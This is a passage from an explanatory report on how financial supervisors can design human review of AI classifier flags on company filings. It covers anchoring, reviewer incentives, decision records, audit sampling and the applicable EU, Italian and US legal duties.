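*Anchoring* is the influence of an earlier suggestion on a later judgement. An obvious way to limit it is to ask for the reviewer's own opinion first. For the invented passage, the reviewer would see the four sentences without a label, score or highlight and record which risk they signal, if any. The screen would then show the flag, and the reviewer could change the answer.

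In the most relevant test, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for problems in X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first didn't slow the work, but these radiologists found the tool less useful.

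Reviewers who responded in the same way would become more sceptical of flags but no better at telling good ones from bad. The invented figures below illustrate this with the 575 flags from the earlier classifier.

| | Flag shown first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 52 |
| Wrong flags accepted, out of 495 | 198 | 124 |
| Accuracy | 63% | 74% |

Accuracy rises by 11 percentage points, but only because most of the flags are wrong and these reviewers reject flags more often. Their d′, which measures how well they tell right flags from wrong ones, is about 1.1 in both columns. The supervisor avoids 74 pointless follow-ups but loses 12 justified ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a justified case does less harm than about six pointless follow-ups, and missing a large fraud would do far more harm than that.

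Giving a first answer doesn't fully protect people from the model's errors. In Chen and colleagues' biography task, participants using highlights often gave up a correct first answer when the model was wrong.

Supervisors also have a problem that the radiologists didn't. The reviewer is looking at the passage because the classifier picked it, so they know it was flagged even when the flag is hidden. Mixing in unflagged passages would help. To limit the extra work, the supervisor could do this for a tenth of the flags, or about 58, with the same number of unflagged passages. At a minute each, the first judgements would take just under two hours. They would also provide a sample of opinions that the flag's label and highlight had not influenced.

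### Slowing the reviewer down

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three forms of it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their experiment, 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked for it. Others saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty, and a control group had no AI.

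The three forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Investigators may enjoy it more than the average crowd worker does, though nobody has tested this with supervisory staff.

The result covers only wrong suggestions. As with judging first, a supervisor would still have to measure how many correct flags reviewers lose when the control slows them down.

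A fixed delay seems the least suitable option for a supervisor. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 575 flags would take almost five hours, and reviewers could spend that time reading email instead of the passage. Showing the highlight only on request takes less time, and a reviewer who already understands the passage can ignore the highlight. But the reviewers most inclined to accept a flag without reading may be the least likely to request it.

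A stepwise display could make better use of the same time. The screen would first show the passage and the risk label, so the reviewer knew what to look for. After the reviewer marked the sentence that seemed most relevant, the screen would reveal the tool's highlight. If both marked S2, the reviewer could go straight to the note on returns. If the reviewer marked S2 and the tool marked S3, the reviewer would see the disagreement before making a decision. This design is inferred from the experiments above, none of which tested it.

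### Arguments for and against without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. He argues that people either ignore recommendations or follow them too readily, and that explanations don't reliably solve either problem. He thinks a tool should instead let people consider their own hypotheses and provide evidence for and against each one, without recommending any. His argument is conceptual, and the paper includes no experiment on the effects of evaluative AI.

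For the invented passage, the reviewer might consider two hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The company counted revenue too early | Distributors may return unsold goods (S2), and a covenant breach gave managers a motive (S3) | The company disclosed the right of return |
| The company accounted for the sales properly | A note shows a sensible amount set aside for returns | Distributors returned far more in January than the company expected |

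Two of the four entries depend on text outside the passage, so the tool would have to search the rest of the report and later filings. That search may be more useful to the reviewer than the table. If the search missed the note, the table would make the company look worse than it should.

A supervisor can't remove the recommendation completely, because the reviewer knows that the classifier chose this passage from 10,000. Having a language model write the arguments for and against a flag also risks false balance, because the model can produce a fluent case for almost anything. If the company's name triggered the flag, the model might still write two plausible arguments on each side, and the reviewer would spend ten minutes weighing them when the right answer was "no signal".

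### Practising on faulty highlights

Another idea is to train reviewers to find a tool's mistakes before they use it. Bharos tested this with 234 people who judged whether reviews were deceptive. During the training, participants clicked on highlighted words, corrected their colours and then saw how well they had done. Correcting the AI's faulty explanations was meant to help them judge when to trust it. Outside the training, they received no feedback on the AI's accuracy.

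After the training, participants relied on the AI less, but they didn't get better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Bharos suggests that seeing the system's weaknesses early may have put people off it. The order of the training examples may also have mattered, since people can form an opinion from the first few and stick to it.

A supervisor that trained its reviewers only on the tool's worst mistakes could get the same result. Better exercises would probably include good flags with bad highlights and bad flags with sensible highlights, so that reviewers learn to judge the flag and the highlight separately. For the invented passage, one exercise could highlight S3 when S2 is the real evidence. Another could highlight S2 in a report whose notes already deal with returns.

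Bharos also found that people's confidence in their decisions was related to the AI's advice. This adds to evidence from staff who check classified documents that confidence is a poor guide to which decisions need a second look.

Unlike corrections made in training, corrections made during everyday work also fix the file under review. The experiment doesn't show whether these corrections change how much a reviewer relies on the highlights over months of use. If they do, reviewers could again come to distrust the highlights in general, particularly when most flags are false alarms. Supervisors can also use the corrections to retrain the classifier.

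### Effort and incentives

Consob's test form made it easier to agree with the program than to disagree. The operator indicated whether the program had processed the content correctly and, if it hadn't, could describe the errors in a notes field. That is reasonable for one person whose job is to test a prototype, but an examiner with hundreds of flags to clear may be tempted to mark them correct to avoid typing.

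Suppose accepting a flag takes one click, but rejecting it requires a written reason that takes 30 seconds. For 495 false alarms, this adds more than four hours. If reviewers instead chose from a short list each time they accepted or rejected a flag, at five seconds per choice, this would take about 48 minutes for all 575 flags. They could add a written note when the list didn't fit. Prenio found that supervisors were lukewarm about tools that added a step, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

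The consequences of accepting or rejecting a flag may affect reviewers' decisions more than how easy the buttons are to press. A reviewer who accepts a flag must write to the company, read the answer and perhaps prepare a referral, whereas rejecting it ends the work. A busy reviewer therefore has a reason to reject borderline flags. Fear of blame could have the opposite effect, because a reviewer who rejects a flag on a company that later collapses will have to explain that decision. None of the experiments measured these pressures, and which is stronger probably depends on the office.

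Performance targets can add to the pressure to approve flags without reading them. Consob plans to measure processing time, the length of each case, and how many complaints staff can process and act on in a week or a month. These are sensible measures of whether the software saves work, but an operator who approved every result without reading it would do well on the first two. To balance them, a supervisor could have a second reviewer judge a small random sample of closed flags without seeing the first decision. If the sample included both accepted and rejected flags, operators couldn't count on avoiding scrutiny by always choosing the same button.

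Reviewers will also want to deal with similar flags together. If a company repeats the sentence about returnable goods in three places, one decision should cover all three. The screen can allow this if it records that the reviewer made one decision rather than three, because the surrounding text may differ. Rejecting 50 flags from different companies at once is harder to justify. A supervisor that often sees this should probably raise the threshold or fix the classifier before asking its reviewers to try harder.

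## Recording decisions, learning from them and answering for them

Months after a reviewer closes a flag, a colleague, the company or a court may ask why the supervisor acted or didn't act on it. By then the reviewer may have changed jobs, and technical staff may have replaced the classifier, so the supervisor needs a record that lets someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the case.

### What a decision record needs

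The table shows a possible record for the invented passage about the two distributors.

| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Document version | Annual report as first filed on 12 March, page 41, with the extracted text | The company may later file a corrected report |
| Model version | Classifier 3.2, threshold 0.70 | Retraining can change scores and highlights |
| Score | 0.82 for "revenue may be overstated" | A later model may score the passage differently |
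| Highlight shown | All of S2, chosen by occlusion | The reviewer may have read little else |
| Reviewer's action | Reviewer 7 chose "needs checking" on 2 April and wrote to the company on 9 April | Someone has to answer for the decision |
| Reason | "The notes give no figure for expected returns", with the pages read | A colleague can check the same pages |
| Later outcome | The company corrected its revenue figure on 4 June | Staff can learn whether the flag was right |

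The record should show which version of the report the reviewer read. If the company then issues a corrected report with a new note on returns, a colleague who opens only that version will think the reviewer overlooked the note. The reviewer should also write down the reason for a decision when making it, and any later change should be a new dated entry. Otherwise someone could rewrite the reason to look better if the company collapses.

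AWARE-FX, the system that scores Hong Kong companies' currency-hedging disclosures, keeps a similar record of the program's own steps, which Wang calls an evidence ledger. It stores the report, page, passage, matched rule, model output and the passage's contribution to the company's score. It also logs files that the program failed to read, because a company can score zero either because it wrote nothing about hedging or because the program couldn't read the table where it did. A supervisor needs the same log for unflagged reports, or a scanning failure will look like a report with nothing to flag.

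Running the model again is a poor substitute for storing what the reviewer saw. Wang moved one commercially hosted model's results to an appendix because he couldn't verify its exact version and settings. The SEC could have similar trouble. Szczepanik acknowledged that it buys many of its AI products as commercial services and may not have access to their code or models. With a commercially hosted model, the supervisor can at least store the exact input and output, the date and the supplier's version label.

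Trerotola and colleagues point out that even a small change to a prompt or keyword list can make results from different months hard to compare. They want supervisors to record who is responsible for each update, to test the system before major changes, and to have criteria for suspending it or restoring an earlier version.

### Why reviewers' verdicts are biased training labels

Supervisors can retrain the classifier on reviewers' verdicts, which they already collect, but those verdicts cover only the passages that the old classifier flagged. In the earlier example with 10,000 passages, reviewers judge the 575 flagged passages and none of the other 9,425, which include 20 of the 100 that deserve follow-up. If developers label every unflagged passage as harmless, those 20 enter the training data with the wrong label. The new classifier may then score similar passages even lower, making reviewers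 even less likely to see them and correct the mistake.

Training a new classifier only on flagged passages would make it greatly overestimate how often passages deserve follow-up, because about 14% of flagged passages do, compared with 1% of all passages. It would also learn nothing about the kinds of risk that the old classifier never flagged.

The verdicts on flagged passages are unreliable too, because the reviewers have already seen the classifier's answer. In the invented comparison of two review orders, reviewers who saw the flag first accepted 64 of the 80 right flags and 198 of the 495 wrong ones. A developer who treated "accepted" as "correct" would have 262 positive examples, about three quarters of them wrong, and would estimate the old classifier's precision at 46% instead of 14%. Anchoring accounts for only 74 of the 198 wrong acceptances, because reviewers who judged the passage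 first still accepted 124 wrong flags.

Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, encountered both problems with maintenance records from GE Aerospace. One of their classifiers used technicians' reports on faulty cockpit displays to predict which parts the workshop had replaced. Its predictions differed from the parts records in 168 of 1,279 test cases, and GE's maintenance engineers reviewed all 168.

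| Engineers' verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The technician's report and the parts record didn't match | 126 |
| The model was wrong | 35 |
| The fault was outside the model's categories | 7 |

At face value, three quarters of the model's apparent errors came from inconsistent records. However, the engineers saw the model's prediction alongside the report and the parts record, and Ihshaish and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that the prediction anchored the engineers' judgements. They also have no measure of how often the engineers agreed with one another.

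Nobody audited the other 1,111 cases, in which the model and the parts record agreed. If both were wrong in 5% of them, the audit missed about 56 errors. Ihshaish and colleagues call the audit exploratory. A supervisor should also treat a review of its own flags as exploratory if the reviewers can see the scores.

### Getting better evidence

#### Blind second reviews

A second reviewer who rechecks closed flags should see only the passage, without the first verdict or the classifier's answer. As with first judgements, the passages to recheck should include some that were not flagged.

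A high rate of agreement between the two reviewers may mean little. If each marked a random 10% of passages as suspicious, they would still agree on 82% of passages, mostly ones that neither had marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Where the reviewers disagree, a third person can look at the evidence, and the record should keep all three opinions.

#### Random samples of unflagged text

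Only unflagged text can show how much the classifier misses. If 20 deserving passages lie among 9,425 unflagged ones, a random sample of 500 should contain about one:

$$500 \times \frac{20}{9{,}425} \approx 1.06$$

The supervisor would then scale up its findings. The sample covers about one nineteenth of the full set, so one miss in the sample represents about 19 in the full set. Together with the 80 deserving passages that the classifier flagged, this gives an estimated recall of 81%, close to the true figure of 80%. But the sample could easily contain no misses, or two.

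| Misses in the sample | Chance | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 81% |
| 2 | 20% | 68% |
| 3 or more | 9% | 59% or lower |

If the supervisor read 500 passages, there would therefore be a one-in-three chance that it would conclude that its classifier misses nothing. To estimate recall to within about ten percentage points, it would need to read roughly 3,200 passages, a third of the unflagged text. That would take 53 hours at one minute each. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every deserving passage they read.

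#### Targeted samples

The supervisor can also start with the passages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 1,000 unflagged passages scored between 0.40 and 0.70 and contain 15 of the 20 misses. If the supervisor reads all 1,000, then a random 500 of the other 8,425 unflagged passages, it will find those 15 misses and probably none of the remaining five.

This takes less than half the time of the larger random sample, but the estimate is less precise. Even if the supervisor finds no misses among 500 low-scoring passages, there could still be about 50 among all 8,425, at the usual 95% confidence level. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 84%. The supervisor would have to count any miss it found among the 500 about 17 times, because each passage in that sample represents about 17, so the record needs to show how each passage entered the sample.

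Comparing two documents on the same subject may also help locate a model's errors. Ihshaish and colleagues also tested classifiers on aviation safety reports, where each incident had a reporter's account and an analyst's summary. Cases where the model classified the two texts differently contained more of its errors than an equal number of cases with its least confident predictions. A supervisor could similarly compare scores for management's commentary and the notes to the accounts. However, the aviation test used equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so the method might find far fewer errors when the risk is rare.

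#### Outcomes from closed cases

A corrected revenue figure is better evidence than a reviewer's first impression, because it doesn't depend on what the screen highlighted. But such outcomes can take years to appear, and they exist mainly for companies that somebody investigated. The record should therefore distinguish "checked and found nothing" from "unknown". Even independently recorded outcomes can be misleading, as mismatches between GE's parts records and its technicians' reports suggest.

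The supervisor also has to pair each outcome with the text that existed when the reviewer decided. In the GE study, the classifier's F1 score was 0.33 on customers' first descriptions of the fault, 0.78 on technicians' diagnoses and 0.91 on descriptions of the finished repair. No change to the model raised the score by more than 0.09. The high score on repair descriptions is weak evidence of how well a classifier could predict the repair from the customer's complaint, because the later texts contain information the customer didn't have.

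A back-test on corrected annual reports would go wrong in the same way, because a sentence such as "we have restated last year's revenue" would give the classifier the answer. Storing the first version of each report prevents this.

Part of the audit sample should stay out of training. Wang notes that using his 300 hand-coded snippets to refine AWARE-FX made them less useful as a final test. A supervisor that retrained its classifier on every audited passage would have no independent way to tell whether the classifier had improved.

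### Companies that write for machine readers

All this evidence can go out of date if companies change how they write. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) studied US companies whose filings attracted many automated downloads, a sign that software was reading them. These companies made their filings easier for software to process and used less language that algorithms would count as negative. The researchers used the 2011 publication of Loughran and McDonald's financial word list as a test. Afterwards, companies with many machine readers cut back on negative words from that list more than on those from an older general list.

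The companies were presumably writing with investors' software in mind, so the study doesn't show how they would respond to a supervisor's tool. They might have a stronger reason to adapt to such a tool, since a flag can lead to an investigation.

If the invented company knew that S2, the sentence about returnable goods, raised its score, it could write "The increase includes sales on customary distribution terms" instead. That might remove the flag, but buyers could still return the goods, and investors would know less.

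That is a good reason to keep keyword lists, thresholds and word weights confidential. A supervisor can still publish the tool's purpose, the documents it covers, its measured error rates and the reviewer's role. It can also tell companies what good disclosure looks like, for example by asking them to state how much revenue is subject to a right of return and how much they have set aside for returns. A company can satisfy that request only by giving investors useful information or by lying about a figure the supervisor can check.

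Some cues are easy to game, even though they seem to encourage better disclosure. An issuer could avoid a mismatch in Consob's green-bond prototype by listing every declared goal in one empty sentence, or by declaring no goals at all.

Secrecy won't last forever, because each letter to a company reveals something about what caught the supervisor's attention. The SEC publishes its comment letters once a review is over, and law firms study them. Random samples of unflagged text can also help the supervisor detect when companies adapt. If the number of flags falls while the samples contain as many deserving passages as before, companies have probably changed their wording but not their conduct. With about one deserving passage per 500, the supervisor would have to combine several years of samples to detect this pattern.

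### The legal duties

#### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output and override it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but many enforcement cases last much longer than that.

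Whether these duties cover a securities supervisor's flagging tool is unsettled. A public authority can count as the user of an AI system, but the duties apply only if the system is high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex, whose financial entries cover judging individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Consob (2024) observed that these uses fall under the Bank of Italy and IVASS, the Italian insurance supervisor, though it expected that firms it supervises might also use such systems. Neither entry describes a supervisor searching company reports for possible misstatements.

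The annex also lists some uses in law enforcement, such as judging the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. A tool that picks passages for an administrative review doesn't fit this category well, but it could if prosecutors used its scores to assess evidence or suspects. In July 2026 the government sent parliament a draft decree that would have Italy's data-protection authority oversee systems in this category, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026).

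Trerotola and colleagues declined to classify Consob's complaints prototype because its classification depends on what the tool does in practice. They cited recital 58 of the Act, under which systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in the offering of financial services should not count as high-risk. The recital gives only weak support for treating a flagging tool as lower risk. It covers only systems that EU law provides for, and a misstatement in an annual report isn't obviously fraud in offering a financial service. A recital also guides interpretation but does not itself create an exemption.

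There is now more time to settle the question, because the main high-risk duties, originally due to apply from August 2026, have been delayed. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which would include a text classifier, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Trerotola and colleagues described the delay as a provisional deal, but it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Trerotola and colleagues recommend that supervisors follow the Act's principles on documentation, traceability and human oversight even if a tool is not high-risk.

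#### Italian Law 132 of 2025

Italy's AI law was published in the official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), on 25 September 2025. Article 3 includes explainability and human oversight among its principles. But it also provides that the law creates no duties for AI systems beyond those in the EU Act, so a company would probably struggle to demand an explanation under Article 3 alone. The paragraph on explainability refers to AI systems and models "for general purposes", and it is unclear whether that includes a small classifier trained to find one kind of risk.

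The law's article on public administration is more directly relevant. Under the bill, AI could only support an authority's decisions, and the person in charge would remain solely responsible for them, according to a paper from the Senato della Repubblica. The Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio, a bar association, summarises the corresponding Article 14 of the final law in *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale* as keeping AI in a supporting role and leaving officials responsible.

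Trerotola and colleagues conclude from the law that each decision must be traceable to a person with the power and responsibility to assess the tool's output critically. They also think the sources, prompts, model versions and human corrections must be traceable. The record also needs times, reasons and the pages read, because a reviewer's name doesn't achieve much if that person accepted 50 flags in five minutes.

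#### The SEC's plan

The SEC is subject to M-25-21, a White House budget-office memorandum that sets minimum safeguards for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If reviewers gather their own evidence before acting, the SEC could reasonably argue that a flag isn't the principal basis for a referral. Decision records would help test that argument by showing how often reviewers rejected flags and what else they read.

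Szczepanik's compliance plan of September 2025 mostly describes what the SEC intended to do. The SEC had already set up a governance group and written a form for its divisions to report whether a use of AI might be high-impact. It still planned to create processes for documenting safeguards and handling waivers, and it had no criteria of its own for waiving a safeguard. It also planned to have each division certify every year that its list of AI uses was complete and identified the high-impact ones. The plan doesn't cover how to explain a flag to a reviewer or a company.

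### Explaining a flag and giving reasons to a company

Consob's study *Insights on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Supervision* (Deriu and Racioppi, 2025) comes closest to addressing what a supervisor owes the company. It reviews the law and recent court decisions and assesses Consob's experimental tools against them. Deriu and Racioppi wrote in their own names, so their conclusions are not Consob's official position. They want supervisors to be able to trace and explain how they reached a result and to respect people's rights to non-discrimination, to a defence and to see documents, as summarised in Consob's *Weekly newsletter year XXXI, No. 30, 1 September 2025* (2025).

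A company can make little use of its right of defence unless it knows what it has to answer. The reasons it needs are different from the explanation that helps a reviewer.

| Reader | Question | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Why did the tool flag this passage? | Without S2, the score falls from 0.82 to 0.41, below the threshold |
| Company receiving a letter | What does the supervisor want to know? | How much of the 18% increase came from the two distributors, and how the company accounted for their right of return |
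| Company facing a penalty | What did it do wrong, and how does the supervisor know? | The accounting rule, the shipping records, and a response to the company's defence |

The first answer describes the classifier, while the other two describe the company's report and conduct. Even if a faithful highlight fully answers the reviewer's question, it isn't evidence that the company broke a rule, so it gives the supervisor no grounds for a penalty. Bauguess warns that a prediction can't be the sole basis for enforcement. A classifier score also doesn't meet the requirement in Italy's general law on administrative procedure that authorities give the facts and legal grounds for their decisions.

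Copying a language model's written justification into a letter is especially risky, because the justification may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The company could then spend weeks answering an argument unrelated to either the flag or the supervisor's real concern. A reviewer who can't explain the question without mentioning the tool probably isn't ready to send it.

The company may still ask why the supervisor chose its report and not a competitor's. Suppose the classifier reacted to the company's name, and the reviewer then asked a sensible question about S2. The question would be justified. But if the tool kept picking that company, the supervisor might be treating it unfairly, and nobody could see the pattern from a single letter.

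The supervisor has to record why the tool highlighted a passage as well as the reviewer's reason for the decision. How much of this record the company may see depends on the rules on access and confidentiality, and a full copy could reveal the cues the tool uses, which the supervisor wants to protect. One compromise is to give the company all the evidence about its own conduct and let a court or an independent auditor inspect the tool's records.
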